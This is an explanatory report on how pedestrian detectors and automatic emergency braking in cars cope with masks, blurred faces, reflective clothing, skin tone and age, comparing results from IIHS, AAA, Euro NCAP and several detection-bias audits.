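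A detector can have a high overall detection rate and still miss many masked people. In Gustafson and colleagues' test, a standard detector found about 98% of people in most groups when every box was counted, however low its confidence score. Masked people make up 6% of FACET. If the detector missed 20% of them, those misses would account for only 1.2 percentage points of the overall miss rate, which could still be about 2%.

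FACET's three thousand masked people are enough to reveal a gap of about one percentage point in detection rates between masked and unmasked people. The two groups would still differ in other ways. For example, FACET deliberately includes doctors and nurses, who often wear masks at work. Showing that masks caused the gap would take a paired test like NIST's, but on pedestrians. FACET's photos also come from a general collection rather than from cameras on cars.

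### Experiments with blurred faces

Research prompted by privacy law provides some indirect evidence. Companies that publish street images in Europe usually have to make people unrecognisable, and researchers want to know whether blurring faces makes the images less useful for training. They train one copy of a detector on the original images and another on altered ones, then test both on original images. The usual score is average precision, which combines misses and false alarms across all thresholds on a scale from 0 to 100 (higher is better).

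Hukkelås and Lindseth did this with Cityscapes, BDD100K and COCO, a collection of everyday photos in which people are often close to the camera. They repeated each training run three times. *R-LiViT* (2025) reports a similar experiment on images from roadside cameras, with three types of detector.

| Images | Detector | Score after training on original images | Score after training on altered images |
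|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Mask R-CNN | 35.0 | 34.9 |
| BDD100K | Mask R-CNN | 32.0 | 31.7 |
| R-LiViT | Faster R-CNN | 37.65 | 37.55 |
| R-LiViT | YOLOv8 | 34.59 | 34.67 |
| R-LiViT | RT-DETR | 31.88 | 31.29 |
| COCO | Keypoint R-CNN | 55.7 | 50.3 |

The scores are for people only. They are not comparable between datasets, partly because the Cityscapes and BDD100K tests score the outline of each person rather than a box. Within each row, the scores for street and roadside images show almost no loss. Alibeigi and colleagues found the same on Zenseact's images, where blurring faces and number plates changed one detector's combined score for vehicles, cycles and pedestrians from 30.23 to 30.17 and another's from 33.62 to 33.67. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) extended the result to general object recognition in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, finding that blurring faces reduced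 accuracy by at most 1%.

COCO is the exception, with a loss of 5.4 points. The face detector found a face for 64% of the people in COCO, so blurring changed far more of the training images. Hukkelås and Lindseth suspect that the network learned to treat blur as a sign of a person and then could not find that sign in the test images, where faces were not blurred. This would be a shortcut like the sidewalk in Zhang and colleagues' example. When computer-generated faces replaced the blur, the loss shrank to 1.4 points. That supports their explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the network trained on blurred faces never learned what a clear face looks like.

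These experiments are an imperfect substitute for a test of masks, mainly because their detectors were trained on altered faces and tested on clear ones, whereas a detector built before 2020 was trained on clear faces and then used on covered ones. The results show that a detector can learn to find distant people without clear faces in its training images, but not how an unfamiliar white or patterned patch would affect it. Blur also leaves skin colour and the shape of the head largely intact, but unlike a mask, it hides the eyes.

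Only 7% of the people in BDD100K had a face to blur, so even a sizeable effect on them would barely change the average score. Painting the faces grey lowered the BDD100K score by 0.6 points. Hukkelås and Lindseth regard this as insignificant, but the drop is several times the variation they report between training runs.

Dietlmeier, Antony and colleagues (2020) came closer to the mask problem by blurring faces in *How important are faces for person re-identification?* Person re-identification means matching images of the same person from different cameras, usually by the whole body. Blurring caused only a very small loss in accuracy, which disappeared when they trained the models on blurred images as well. Re-identification starts from images in which someone has already located the person, so these results don't directly measure how often a detector misses people. Still, faces probably matter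 more for telling people apart than for noticing that someone is there.

### Masks in training images

Before 2020, most available pictures of masks showed people at work. Shield (2023), in *Masked Faces in Context (MASON) for Masked Face Detection and Classification*, a master's thesis at the University of Minnesota, examined MAFA, a 2017 collection of 30,811 images. Many are stock photos of health workers and builders, and some of the objects treated as masks are hands or fans. Shield built a new collection, MASON, from 2,058 newer web images of people in places such as schools, parks and trains during the pandemic. Although MAFA is many times larger, the same face detector was 52% accurate after training on MAFA and 86% accurate after training on MASON.

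The choice of training images clearly mattered, but everyday masks were only one of the differences between MAFA and MASON. Shield's more detailed results do not fit neatly with masks as the explanation. Face shields were absent from the sample of MAFA that Shield checked, yet training on MASON raised the detection rate for faces behind shields by only 18 percentage points, from 53% to 71%. For faces turned towards the camera, which made up 69% of the MAFA sample, it rose by 42 points, from 40% to 82%. Shield also collected the test images, which may resemble MASON in their crowding, setting or source.

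The number of masked pedestrians in a dataset depends on where it was recorded as well as when. Masks were already common in parts of East Asia before the pandemic. *Fairness in Open-Source Face Mask Detection Algorithms* (Zullich and Santacatterina, 2023) cites a claim that many early pandemic datasets consisted overwhelmingly of Asian or other light-skinned people, because those were the pictures of masks people could find. Driving datasets mostly come from elsewhere. Alibeigi and colleagues list KITTI and A2D2 from German cities, Waymo Open and Argoverse 2 from American ones, and nuScenes from Boston and Singapore. Of the earlier datasets in their comparison, only ONCE comes from China. Detectors trained on images of German or American streets from before 2020 probably had very few examples of masked pedestrians.

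The pandemic did not immediately correct this, because it also took test cars off the road. *Cars Idled, AV Makers Keep Rolling*, a newsletter article from 2020, describes how the data-labelling firm Scale AI spent the time adding more detailed labels to its existing datasets. Because the images themselves were old, this work did not add any new appearances to the data.

Masked pedestrians are laborious to find even in later footage. *Fast & Efficient Normalizing Flows and Applications of Image Generative Models* (2025) notes that public datasets generally treat face detection and driving separately, so images with mask labels seldom show pedestrians in traffic. Software could not reliably add the missing labels. Zullich and Santacatterina found more than 150 publications on detecting masks but only six programs they could run, some of which did very poorly on new images. Shield's classifier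 correctly classified 94% of the largest faces but only 82% of those under 37 pixels across, the size of most faces in street scenes. Faces in several driving datasets, including nuScenes and A2D2, are also blurred before release, which makes masks harder for human annotators to see.

### Gaze, head direction and larger coverings

Some driving software uses the face to predict what a pedestrian will do, because someone who has looked at an approaching car may be less likely to step in front of it. In 2020 Scale AI was developing a tool to predict the intentions of drivers and pedestrians from their gaze. Zenseact offers a version of its images in which generated faces replace the real ones but keep each person's line of sight, so researchers can still study intentions.

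Masks could affect these functions even if they do not impair detection. Programs often estimate head direction from landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and the base of the nose. Golob measured how far predicted landmarks fell from their true positions, as a fraction of the distance between the eyes. With five landmarks and the neural face detector, drawn masks raised the average error from 0.067 to 0.129. Four of those landmarks are corners of the eyes, which a mask leaves visible. The fifth, at the base of the nose, could account for the whole increase if it were misplaced by about a quarter of the distance between the eyes. These averages exclude faces that the detector missed.

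Distance limits gaze detection more than masks do. At 22 metres, an eye three centimetres wide covers two or three pixels in Zenseact's camera, too few to show where a person is looking. Software can detect gaze only at closer range or through a lens with a narrower field of view. Otherwise, it has to rely on posture and the direction of the head and body.

Hoods, veils and helmets may affect pedestrian detection more than masks do, because they change the outline of the head. A long veil or robe can also hide the shape of the legs, which seemed to matter most for the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested. Shield's results include head coverings, but only for face detection. The detector trained on MAFA found 42% of faces with head coverings, and the detector trained on MASON found 73%. FACET has labels for headscarves and hats, so it could be used to test how well detectors find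 whole people wearing them.

Costumes are the extreme case of changed appearance. In a Halloween statement, Waymo (2019) described training its self-driving system to recognise pedestrians "in their many appearances", including people dressed as witches or eight-armed spiders. The company gave no miss rates.

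## Reflective clothing and automatic emergency braking

Two American organisations have made the paired comparison for reflective clothing that is missing for masks, using cars sold to the public. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, published tests of three models from 2023. AAA, the motoring club, followed in October with tests of four newer cars. In both studies, some cars that braked for a mannequin in ordinary dark clothes did not brake at all when it wore reflective strips.

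The tests took place mostly at night, when pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB) is weakest. The IIHS study, *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025), cites earlier research in which PAEB cut the rate of police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27%. That benefit did not appear on unlit roads at night, yet nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes happen in the dark.

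People who walk in those conditions are usually advised to wear reflective clothing. Retroreflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver, who sits just behind the headlights. Strips on the wrists, elbows, knees and ankles work especially well, because drivers recognise the moving pattern as a person walking. Kidd and Spivey wanted to know whether such clothing, or better street lighting, also helps a car's automatic emergency braking.

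### Three cars and four outfits

IIHS tested a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h towards a crossing while an adult-sized mannequin crossed from the near or far side of the road. The mannequin wore one of four outfits: all black, all white, black with a retroreflective running jacket, or black with retroreflective strips three centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. The lighting at the crossing was off, at 10 lux, or at 20 lux, the level the US highway authority recommends.

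Combining two directions, three lighting levels and four outfits gave 24 conditions, all with low beams. The researchers added two more conditions with high beams, an unlit road and the mannequin in black. They allowed up to three runs per car in each condition, but stopped early if the car showed a pattern of not responding, or if it slowed by no more than 3 km/h or by at least 37 km/h twice in a row. This rule reduced a possible 234 runs to 167, about two per car in each condition.

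Two matching runs are weak evidence of reliability. A car that stops four times in five would stop in both runs 64% of the time. Kidd and Spivey ran no significance tests. The results that recur at several lighting levels and in both crossing directions are the most persuasive.

The CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of its 55 runs, the CX-5 in 88% of its 59 and the Forester in 2% of its 53 (one collision). These percentages depend on the researchers' mix of test conditions, so they are not estimates of how often the cars would hit real pedestrians. They also count low-speed and full-speed impacts equally. The CX-5 collided slightly more often than the CR-V but slowed by 41% on average, compared with 22% for the CR-V.

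The breakdown by outfit is more informative. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the press release for the study, gives the average reduction in speed on low beams:

| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
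| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the mannequin in reflective strips at any lighting level. For the Mazda, this is clear evidence that the strips made braking worse, because the car always slowed at least somewhat for the same mannequin in plain black.

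On low beams without street lighting, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so those runs cannot show whether reflective strips made its response worse. In the lit runs, it slowed by just 9% for black clothing at 10 lux, which also left little room for a worse result. The clearest comparisons are with white clothing at 10 lux, for which the car came close to stopping, and with black and white clothing at 20 lux, for which it slowed by 39% and 62%. At 20 lux it did not slow for either reflective outfit.

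Brightness alone did not cause the problem. The Honda did best when the mannequin wore white, and the Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothing when the road was unlit or dimly lit. More light from the car also helped. With high beams on an unlit road, the Honda slowed by 40% and the Mazda by 68% for the mannequin in black.

The Forester stopped in time in every run but one, in which the mannequin wore reflective strips under 10 lux of lighting. IIHS states that the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run, but it also gives 82% as the average for all runs with that outfit and lighting level. If the car stopped fully in the other runs, it must have slowed much less in the one that failed. The stopping rule and the total of 53 runs imply five runs in this condition, which would put the speed reduction in the failed run at about 10%. That would also fit the Forester's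 overall average of 98%, whereas an 82% reduction in its worst run would have produced an average that rounds to 100%. The Forester still did far better than the other two cars, but its one failure was probably close to a full-speed collision, and it involved the same outfit that the other two cars failed to handle.

### Certified work clothing on four newer cars

Road workers wear reflective strips sewn onto fluorescent yellow or orange fabric, not black. Kidd and Spivey thought that this brighter background might preserve the shape of the body, but they left the question to future research.

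Nine months later, AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) tested a mannequin in either its standard clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with retroreflective strips. The fluorescent outfit met the American National Standards Institute's Class 3 requirements for high-visibility clothing, and many road workers and emergency crews wear clothing of this class.

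AAA tested a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. It chose these cars because it had tested their predecessors in 2019, when none of the four braked in any night run. Each car again drove at 40 km/h while the mannequin crossed at walking pace. A driver held the accelerator steady and released it within half a second of any warning, but did not brake or steer. At night the cars used low beams on an unlit road. AAA made five daytime and five nighttime runs per car with each outfit.

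In daylight, the high-visibility clothing did not make collisions more frequent. The Accord, Camry and Malibu avoided the mannequin in all five runs with each outfit. The Model 3 avoided it in three of five runs with the standard clothes and four of five with the high-visibility clothing. With the standard clothes, it never applied its emergency brakes and avoided those three collisions only because it slowed when the driver released the accelerator. With the high-visibility clothing, it braked in every run.

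At night the cars diverged. The table counts an avoided collision as an impact speed of zero.

| Car | Avoided, standard clothes | Avoided, high-visibility | Average impact speed, standard clothes | Average impact speed, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 19.5 km/h | 40.4 km/h |
| Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 km/h | 0 km/h |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 21.3 km/h | 9.8 km/h |
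| Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 km/h | 0 km/h |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 10.9 km/h | 12.6 km/h |

The Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs when the mannequin wore high-visibility clothing. The total across cars hides this failure, because together the cars avoided one more collision with the clothing than without it. An overall miss rate can hide a subgroup in the same way, though it averages over people instead of cars. The overall result was worse with the clothing when measured by average impact speed, which rose because the Accord's five full-speed impacts outweighed the gains of the Malibu and the Model 3.

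### How much five runs can establish

With five runs per outfit, chance could explain several of these differences. The Accord braked in three of its ten night runs, all with the standard clothes. If clothing had no effect, a car that braked in three of ten runs would do so only with the standard clothes one time in twelve. For the Malibu, a gain at least as large as the one AAA saw would arise by chance about one time in four. By chance alone, the Model 3's single collision was equally likely to happen with either outfit.

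Perfect and zero scores over five runs are also weaker evidence than they look. A car that fails one time in eight would still pass five runs in a row about half the time, so the Camry's record does not prove that it is reliable. If the Accord's true rate of avoiding collisions with people in high-visibility clothing were 45%, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all five runs.

AAA also completed the runs with standard clothes before it changed the outfit, so anything else that changed during the evening could have affected the comparison. It is hard to think of a change that would disable the Accord's emergency braking, improve the Malibu's and not affect the Camry's, but alternating the outfits would have removed the doubt without adding any runs.

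The IIHS results strengthen the evidence that the Accord fails to respond to pedestrians in reflective clothing. A different Honda, tested on a different track with different reflective clothing, also did not respond in any trial. The two failures are unlikely to be a coincidence, though neither study establishes that the cars share a camera or software. The Malibu's improvement has no similar support and may well be due to chance.

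Five runs with one car, one mannequin and one set of clothes measure how consistently that car responds to that scene. More runs would not show how it would respond to a shorter person, a torn vest or a worker bending over a trench. The seven models are also not a random sample, so they can't show what share of the cars on the road have the problem. The two studies establish that some popular cars have it and that other cars avoid it.

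### Possible causes

Both studies changed the clothes but kept the car, mannequin and route the same. They are therefore good evidence that the change in appearance caused the fall in performance, but much weaker evidence about why it did.

A braking test measures the whole chain from camera to brakes, which makes failures hard to attribute. A car that does not brake may have missed the person or detected something with too low a confidence score, or its planning software may not have triggered the brakes. The Malibu's night runs show that registering a hazard does not ensure timely braking. In its two collisions with the mannequin in high-visibility clothing, the car gave its earliest warnings, at 16 and 18 metres, but applied the brakes later than in the three runs where it avoided a collision.

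When the transport news site Streetsblog USA asked Kidd why the Honda and the Mazda had performed poorly, he could not explain it exactly (*Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People*, 2025). Neither IIHS nor AAA had access to the cars' training data, camera images or internal scores. Still, the results fit some explanations better than others.

Of the possible explanations, a lack of training examples most resembles Koopman's account of the system that missed people in yellow. If Honda's and Mazda's training images contained few people in reflective clothing, their detectors may never have learned to recognise them. But the Accord avoided the mannequin in high-visibility clothing in all five daytime runs, so it can recognise a person dressed that way. Any shortage would have to be in night-time images, where headlights make the dull grey strips the brightest things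 in the scene. This is plausible, because a dataset can contain thousands of images of road workers with hardly any taken in the dark.

Rarity alone does not explain the Mazda's results. A running jacket made entirely of reflective fabric is surely rarer than work clothing with reflective strips, yet the Mazda slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothing in two of the three lighting conditions.

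Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have processed strips on black clothing as "a segmented form rather than a complete human form". On a dark road, the camera would record a set of bright bars with nothing between them. This explanation fits the Mazda's results well, because the jacket forms one continuous bright shape and the strips do not. It could also explain why the Honda responded to neither the jacket nor the strips, if its detector relies on visible legs. The jacket brightens the torso but leaves the black trousers dark, and the detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed people much more often when their legs were hidden. The AAA results are harder to explain. Fluorescent fabric between the strips should have helped to fill in the outline, but the Accord still did not respond. However, fluorescent colours depend mainly on daylight for their brightness, so the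 outfit may have looked more like bars on a dark background at night than it does by day.

Camera exposure is another possible explanation. Reflective material in a headlight beam can be far brighter than anything around it and may saturate part of the image, or the camera may darken the whole picture to compensate, so that the rest of the body disappears. NIST raised a similar concern about black and white masks. The Honda's failure with both reflective outfits would fit this explanation, but the Mazda's results fit it poorly, since the jacket has a much larger reflective area than the strips and should have caused more trouble.

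The choice of sensors could also matter, because radar does not need light. All three cars in the IIHS study had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. Two of the three failed to respond to the strips, so at least one car with radar failed. Perhaps the software brakes for a pedestrian only when the camera confirms that the object is a person, which would reduce needless braking but leave the car dependent on the camera. Kidd and Spivey leave open whether the fault lies in the hardware or in algorithms that are "too brittle".

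These causes can combine. For example, the strips may break up a person's outline, and the detector may fail because its training images contained too few broken outlines. Adding images of people in reflective clothing at night would then probably help. But if glare hid the body from the camera, the new images would have the same defect, and the detector could at best learn to recognise people by the pattern of strips alone. The different results with the jacket suggest that the two companies' systems may have different problems.

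A manufacturer could test these explanations fairly cheaply. Recorded camera images would show whether the body is still visible. Strips of matt white cloth on black clothing would keep the broken pattern but remove most of the glare, while a fully reflective suit would keep the glare but remove the broken pattern. Repeating the retraining comparison suggested earlier for yellow clothing, but with night images of reflective clothing, would test the role of training data. Neither Honda nor Mazda has said whether it has run any of these tests.

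### The standard mannequin

The CR-V that failed to respond to reflective clothing had done fairly well in IIHS's regular night test. Before 2024, IIHS rated pedestrian braking separately for day and night. The CR-V earned "advanced" at night and the Forester earned "superior", the highest grade. IIHS had not rated the CX-5. The adult and child mannequins in these tests wear a black shirt and blue trousers.

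The rating was somewhat informative, since the car with the higher grade also performed better with the new outfits. But a buyer who read "advanced" had no reason to suspect that the car might not slow at all for someone in a reflective jacket. The buyer also could not have learned from the grade that the CR-V did not slow for a mannequin in black on low beams at 40 km/h. IIHS runs its night tests with both low and high beams, so good results on high beams can make up for poor ones on low beams.

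Laboratories use a standard mannequin so that their results are comparable and the target resembles a person on radar as well as on camera. Kidd and Spivey warn, however, that the specifications "may encourage narrow design" of the algorithms and so limit how well they work on real roads. This can happen without cheating, because engineers know in advance what the target looks like, how fast it moves and where it will cross. They can test their own car against the same mannequin, adjusting thresholds and adding training images until it passes. Their score does not drop if the system then works less well on people in other clothes.

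Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, takes a similar view of its own tests. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues write for the organisation that systems tuned to narrow test conditions can score highly and then do worse after small, realistic changes. In their trials of four cars, some systems that did well in the basic scenario braked much less once the testers added traffic cones, a parked car or an object that partly hid the pedestrian. The trials also included a high-visibility jacket and a dark dress, but the paper does not identify either as a critical change.

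The clothing studies are consistent with manufacturers designing their systems narrowly around the test mannequin's standard outfit, but do not prove it. The Forester faced the same standard test as the CR-V and handled almost every outfit, so the test does not force manufacturers into a narrow design. Showing that the mannequin shaped the design would require knowing how Honda tuned its system, or finding that cars in general do better with the standard outfit than with equally visible alternatives. The Malibu and the Model 3, however, did no worse with the unfamiliar clothes. A change in the tests is still justified, because a standard outfit gives manufacturers no reward for making a car work with other clothes.

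### Responses by late 2026

Both manufacturers responded when the IIHS study appeared. Mazda told Streetsblog USA that its engineers were already using the results, with particular attention to pedestrians at night. Honda promised to analyse IIHS's "non-standard pedestrian AEB testing" closely to improve future models. The outfits were indeed outside the standard test, but road workers wear similar reflective strips every night. In these statements, neither company explained the cause of the failures, gave a date for a fix, or mentioned cars already sold.

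Kidd and Spivey recommended that testing organisations add other outfits, and AAA asked regulators and standards bodies to include high-visibility clothing. Euro NCAP has gone furthest towards this, though not very far. Since January 2026, its ratings have included "robustness layers", which are variations on the basic scenarios. The July 2026 version of its *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* lists appearance as one of these layers and defines it as a difference in colour, accessories or shape. An earlier working draft gave reflective and dark clothing as examples for pedestrians.

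The new appearance layer is worth about 1% of the points in scenarios where a pedestrian crosses the road ahead of the car. According to Palao and colleagues, robustness layers make up about 10% of the score for frontal collisions. The protocol divides that share equally among ten layers in the crossing scenarios.

Euro NCAP also does not check appearance on a test track. It can order a track test if it has doubts about some other layers, such as roadside clutter and headlight glare, but for appearance the manufacturer supplies the evidence. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) asks for at least three video clips, each three to five seconds long, that show the system classifying pedestrians of varied appearance. The template has spaces for detection rates but sets no minimum, and it allows companies to leave out figures they consider commercially sensitive. Three successful clips chosen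 from a company's own recordings show that its system can detect such pedestrians, but not how often it misses them. The template also does not specify which clothes the clips must show, so a manufacturer could supply clips of people in raincoats and sun hats and none of people wearing reflective strips.

Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), a guide for laboratories setting up the track tests, covers the pedestrian's speed and starting position, clutter, obstructions and glare, but has no section on clothing. The pedestrian target still follows ISO 19206-2, an international standard from 2018.

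IIHS does not appear to have changed its own test. Its *Test protocols and technical information*, which lists documents as recent as February 2026, still gives a pedestrian braking protocol from January 2024, a year older than the clothing study. *Future test programs and supplemental information*, which includes drafts from June 2026, has nothing on pedestrian clothing. The current test varies the speed, the headlights and the pedestrian's walking direction, but the description in *Front crash prevention* does not mention varying the clothing.

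The rating now matters more because IIHS (2026) made a "good" result in the pedestrian test a condition of its highest award for 2026, Top Safety Pick+. The Forester and the Camry received that award. The Accord received the lower one, Top Safety Pick, which requires only an "acceptable" result. A buyer can't learn from these awards whether any of the cars will brake for someone in reflective clothing.

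A 2024 US rule would require new cars from September 2029 to have automatic braking that detects pedestrians both by day and in the dark. In late November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed moving the deadline to September 2031, as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. The agency's head argued that the technology had not progressed as much as expected. For its mannequins, the rule relies on the same 2018 edition of ISO 19206-2 that Euro NCAP uses, according to a NIST database of standards cited in federal regulations. Manufacturers can therefore design around one target for both markets.

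Kidd told Streetsblog USA that governments should keep recommending reflective strips, because human drivers see them and can react. The risk is to road workers and other pedestrians when the driver is looking elsewhere, which is the situation PAEB is meant to handle.

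## Skin tone, age and missed pedestrians

IIHS and AAA could change a mannequin's clothes and keep everything else the same. Researchers cannot do this with a real person's age or skin colour, so they mostly take existing street images, label the people in them, and compare how often a detector misses each group. These audits have repeatedly found that detectors miss children far more often than adults. One widely reported study also found that detectors miss people with darker skin more often, but the difference largely disappeared in the revised version.

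### How an audit works

Driving datasets mark where people are but rarely record traits such as age or skin tone, so annotators look at each person and assign a category, such as adult or child. Several people usually label the same images independently, because annotators can disagree about small or dark images. The researchers then run a trained detector, match its boxes with the annotated ones, and calculate a miss rate for each subgroup. Most audits compare only misses, because a false alarm doesn't correspond to a real person whose age or skin tone could be labeled.

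Chance alone will produce some difference between two groups. A common check, the two-proportion z-test, divides the difference by the amount that random sampling would typically cause:

z = (m₁ − m₂) ÷ √(m × (1 − m) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the two groups, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in them, and m is the miss rate for both groups combined. By convention, a difference is significant if z is above about 2 or below about −2. In very large samples even trivial differences are significant, so Khoshkdahan and colleagues also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a gap independently of the number of people.

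A significant gap between groups can still have a cause other than the labelled attribute. For example, one group may appear more often at night, in crowds or far from the camera. *ICON²* (2023) criticises earlier audits for lacking a consistent way to separate such factors. Its worked example, on neighbourhood income, controls for size, occlusion and time of day.

### The 2019 study of skin tone

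*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) used the BDD100K dataset, whose images come from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. It sorted people by the Fitzpatrick scale, which was devised to predict how easily skin burns, and counted types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker.

The researchers' first attempt to label skin tone failed because even the same annotator gave different answers for the same small picture at different times. They therefore kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, for example 65 pixels wide and 155 high. Three online workers labelled each of the 4,979 such people in the training images, and a label counted if two of them agreed. This produced 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people, a ratio of roughly 3.5 to 1. In the validation images, which the dataset reserves for testing, the researchers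 themselves labelled 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

About 29% of the pedestrians who appear large in the training images fell into neither group. Many of them were probably in deep shadow, so the audit provides less evidence about people who are hard to see in the images.

The main test used eight versions of two standard detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, trained on COCO's everyday photos rather than on BDD100K. Wilson and colleagues scored them by average precision, at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5 and at a stricter 0.75. A predicted box the same size as the true box fails the stricter threshold if it is shifted sideways by more than a seventh of its width. The table gives scores averaged over the eight detectors.

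| Images | Lighter / darker-skinned people | Score at 0.5, lighter / darker | Score at 0.75, lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 387 / 100 | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Validation, partly hidden people removed | not given | 94.9 / 94.8 | 74.6 / 62.1 |
| Training | 2,724 / 789 | 90.7 / 93.2 | 62.0 / 62.2 |
| Training, partly hidden people removed | 1,855 / 570 | 94.6 / 95.1 | 68.6 / 65.1 |

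The study is known for the 11-point gap in the first row, but at the usual overlap threshold the same detectors did almost equally well on both groups. They generally found the darker-skinned people but drew less accurate boxes around them, which is a much less serious problem for a car than having no box.

The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculated that a detector's score for the 100 darker-skinned people could be off by 17 points, and that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people. These detectors had not been trained on the dataset's training images, so those images could serve as a larger test sample, and in that sample the gap disappeared. The researchers report this in an appendix and suggest that the cause was either sampling error or a large difference between the two sets of images.

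### Occlusion, darkness and the weight of each example

Wilson and colleagues tested several possible causes of the gap. One was that darker-skinned people appeared more often in crowds, where other pedestrians might hide them. Removing partly hidden people from the validation images widened the gap slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so occlusion does not explain the original result. It does affect the comparison, because removing partly hidden people from the training images produced a gap of 3.5 points where there had been none.

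To examine lighting, the researchers compared day and night results from a detector trained on BDD100K. By day, it scored 63.9 for lighter-skinned people and 58.4 for darker-skinned people at the stricter overlap threshold, so nighttime darkness could not explain the whole gap. At night, it scored higher for darker-skinned people, 53.2 compared with 41.7, but the night sample included only 15 darker-skinned people, too few to support a conclusion.

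In their last test, Wilson and colleagues addressed the imbalance in the training data, which can give the larger group up to 3.5 times the influence on the average loss. They increased the weight of darker-skinned people and trained the detector again. With triple weight, the strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1, and higher weights did no better. Georgia Tech, where the team worked, reported in a news article that the team was "able to correct for the inequity" this way, but most of the gap at the stricter overlap remained.

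When a group is small in the training data, it receives little emphasis in training, and the model has fewer different people to learn from. The experiment helps separate these two problems because extra weight can correct only the first. The remaining gap could come from the second problem, from chance, or from something unrelated to the data.

BDD100K's 3.5-to-1 imbalance also cannot have caused the 11-point gap, because those eight detectors were not trained on BDD100K. COCO may have a similar imbalance, but Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) note in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* that the exact composition of its 262,465 people is unknown.

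### A finding that did not survive revision

A larger audit, Li, Sarro and colleagues' *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023), attracted more attention four years later. It tested eight detectors, four general-purpose and four specialised for pedestrians, on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. Two annotators labelled the age and gender of people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. According to a King's College London press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), detection accuracy was almost 20% higher for adults than for children and just over 7.5% higher for lighter-skinned people than for darker-skinned people.

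The latest version of the paper, now called *Bias Behind the Wheel*, still reports the age gap but no longer finds an overall gap for skin tone. The figures are averages over the eight detectors.

| | Early version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, children | 46.57% | 43.89% |
| Miss rate, adults | 26.91% | 23.75% |
| Difference by skin tone | 7.52 points | 0.44 points, not significant |
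| Miss rate at night, women | 40.05% | 36.57% |
| Miss rate at night, men | 36.55% | 33.20% |

YOLOX and RetinaNet accounted for 7.34 points of the original 7.52-point gap. Both detectors missed 38.78% of darker-skinned people, compared with 8.08% and 10.76% of lighter-skinned people, respectively. This should have looked odd at the time, because Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN missed fewer than 5% of the same darker-skinned people. In the latest version, YOLOX and RetinaNet miss no more than about 5% of them at any level of image contrast. Such a large change probably means the researchers corrected how they ran or scored these two detectors.

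The individual detectors that still show a significant difference miss lighter-skinned people more often. The early version also found that low contrast widened the gap, but the average gap is now below one point at all three contrast levels.

Li and colleagues took their skin-tone labels from Wilson and colleagues' 2019 study, and the totals match the 3,513 people in that study's training images. Wilson and colleagues had also found no disadvantage for darker skin among those people at the usual overlap. The two studies agree, but they tested different detectors on the same pedestrians, so the result may not hold for others. The sample is also too small for a difference of less than 1.7 percentage points to reach significance when a detector misses about 5% of people.

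The press release also attributed the reported higher miss rate for darker skin to the larger number of light-skinned people in the main training datasets. That explanation was plausible, but the revised results do not show the difference it was meant to explain. The original claim still circulates. In 2025, Khoshkdahan and colleagues listed a higher miss rate for darker skin among the biases that earlier research had established.

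### Skin, light and the camera

The 2024 study by Pathiraja and colleagues shows how much the measured effect of skin tone can depend on which photos researchers select. They ran DETR, a detector trained on COCO, on photos from FACET, which are labeled for skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale. To simulate darkness, they multiplied every pixel's brightness by a factor between 0 and 1. At every level of darkness, the detector did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on those with the darkest.

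The researchers then kept only photos in which everyone had the same skin tone, and the result reversed. The detector did better on darker-skinned people by every measure except its average confidence in correct detections. They suspect that the mix of people in a photo affects how the detector distributes its boxes and confidence scores. The selected photos may also differ from the full set in how crowded they are and where they were taken.

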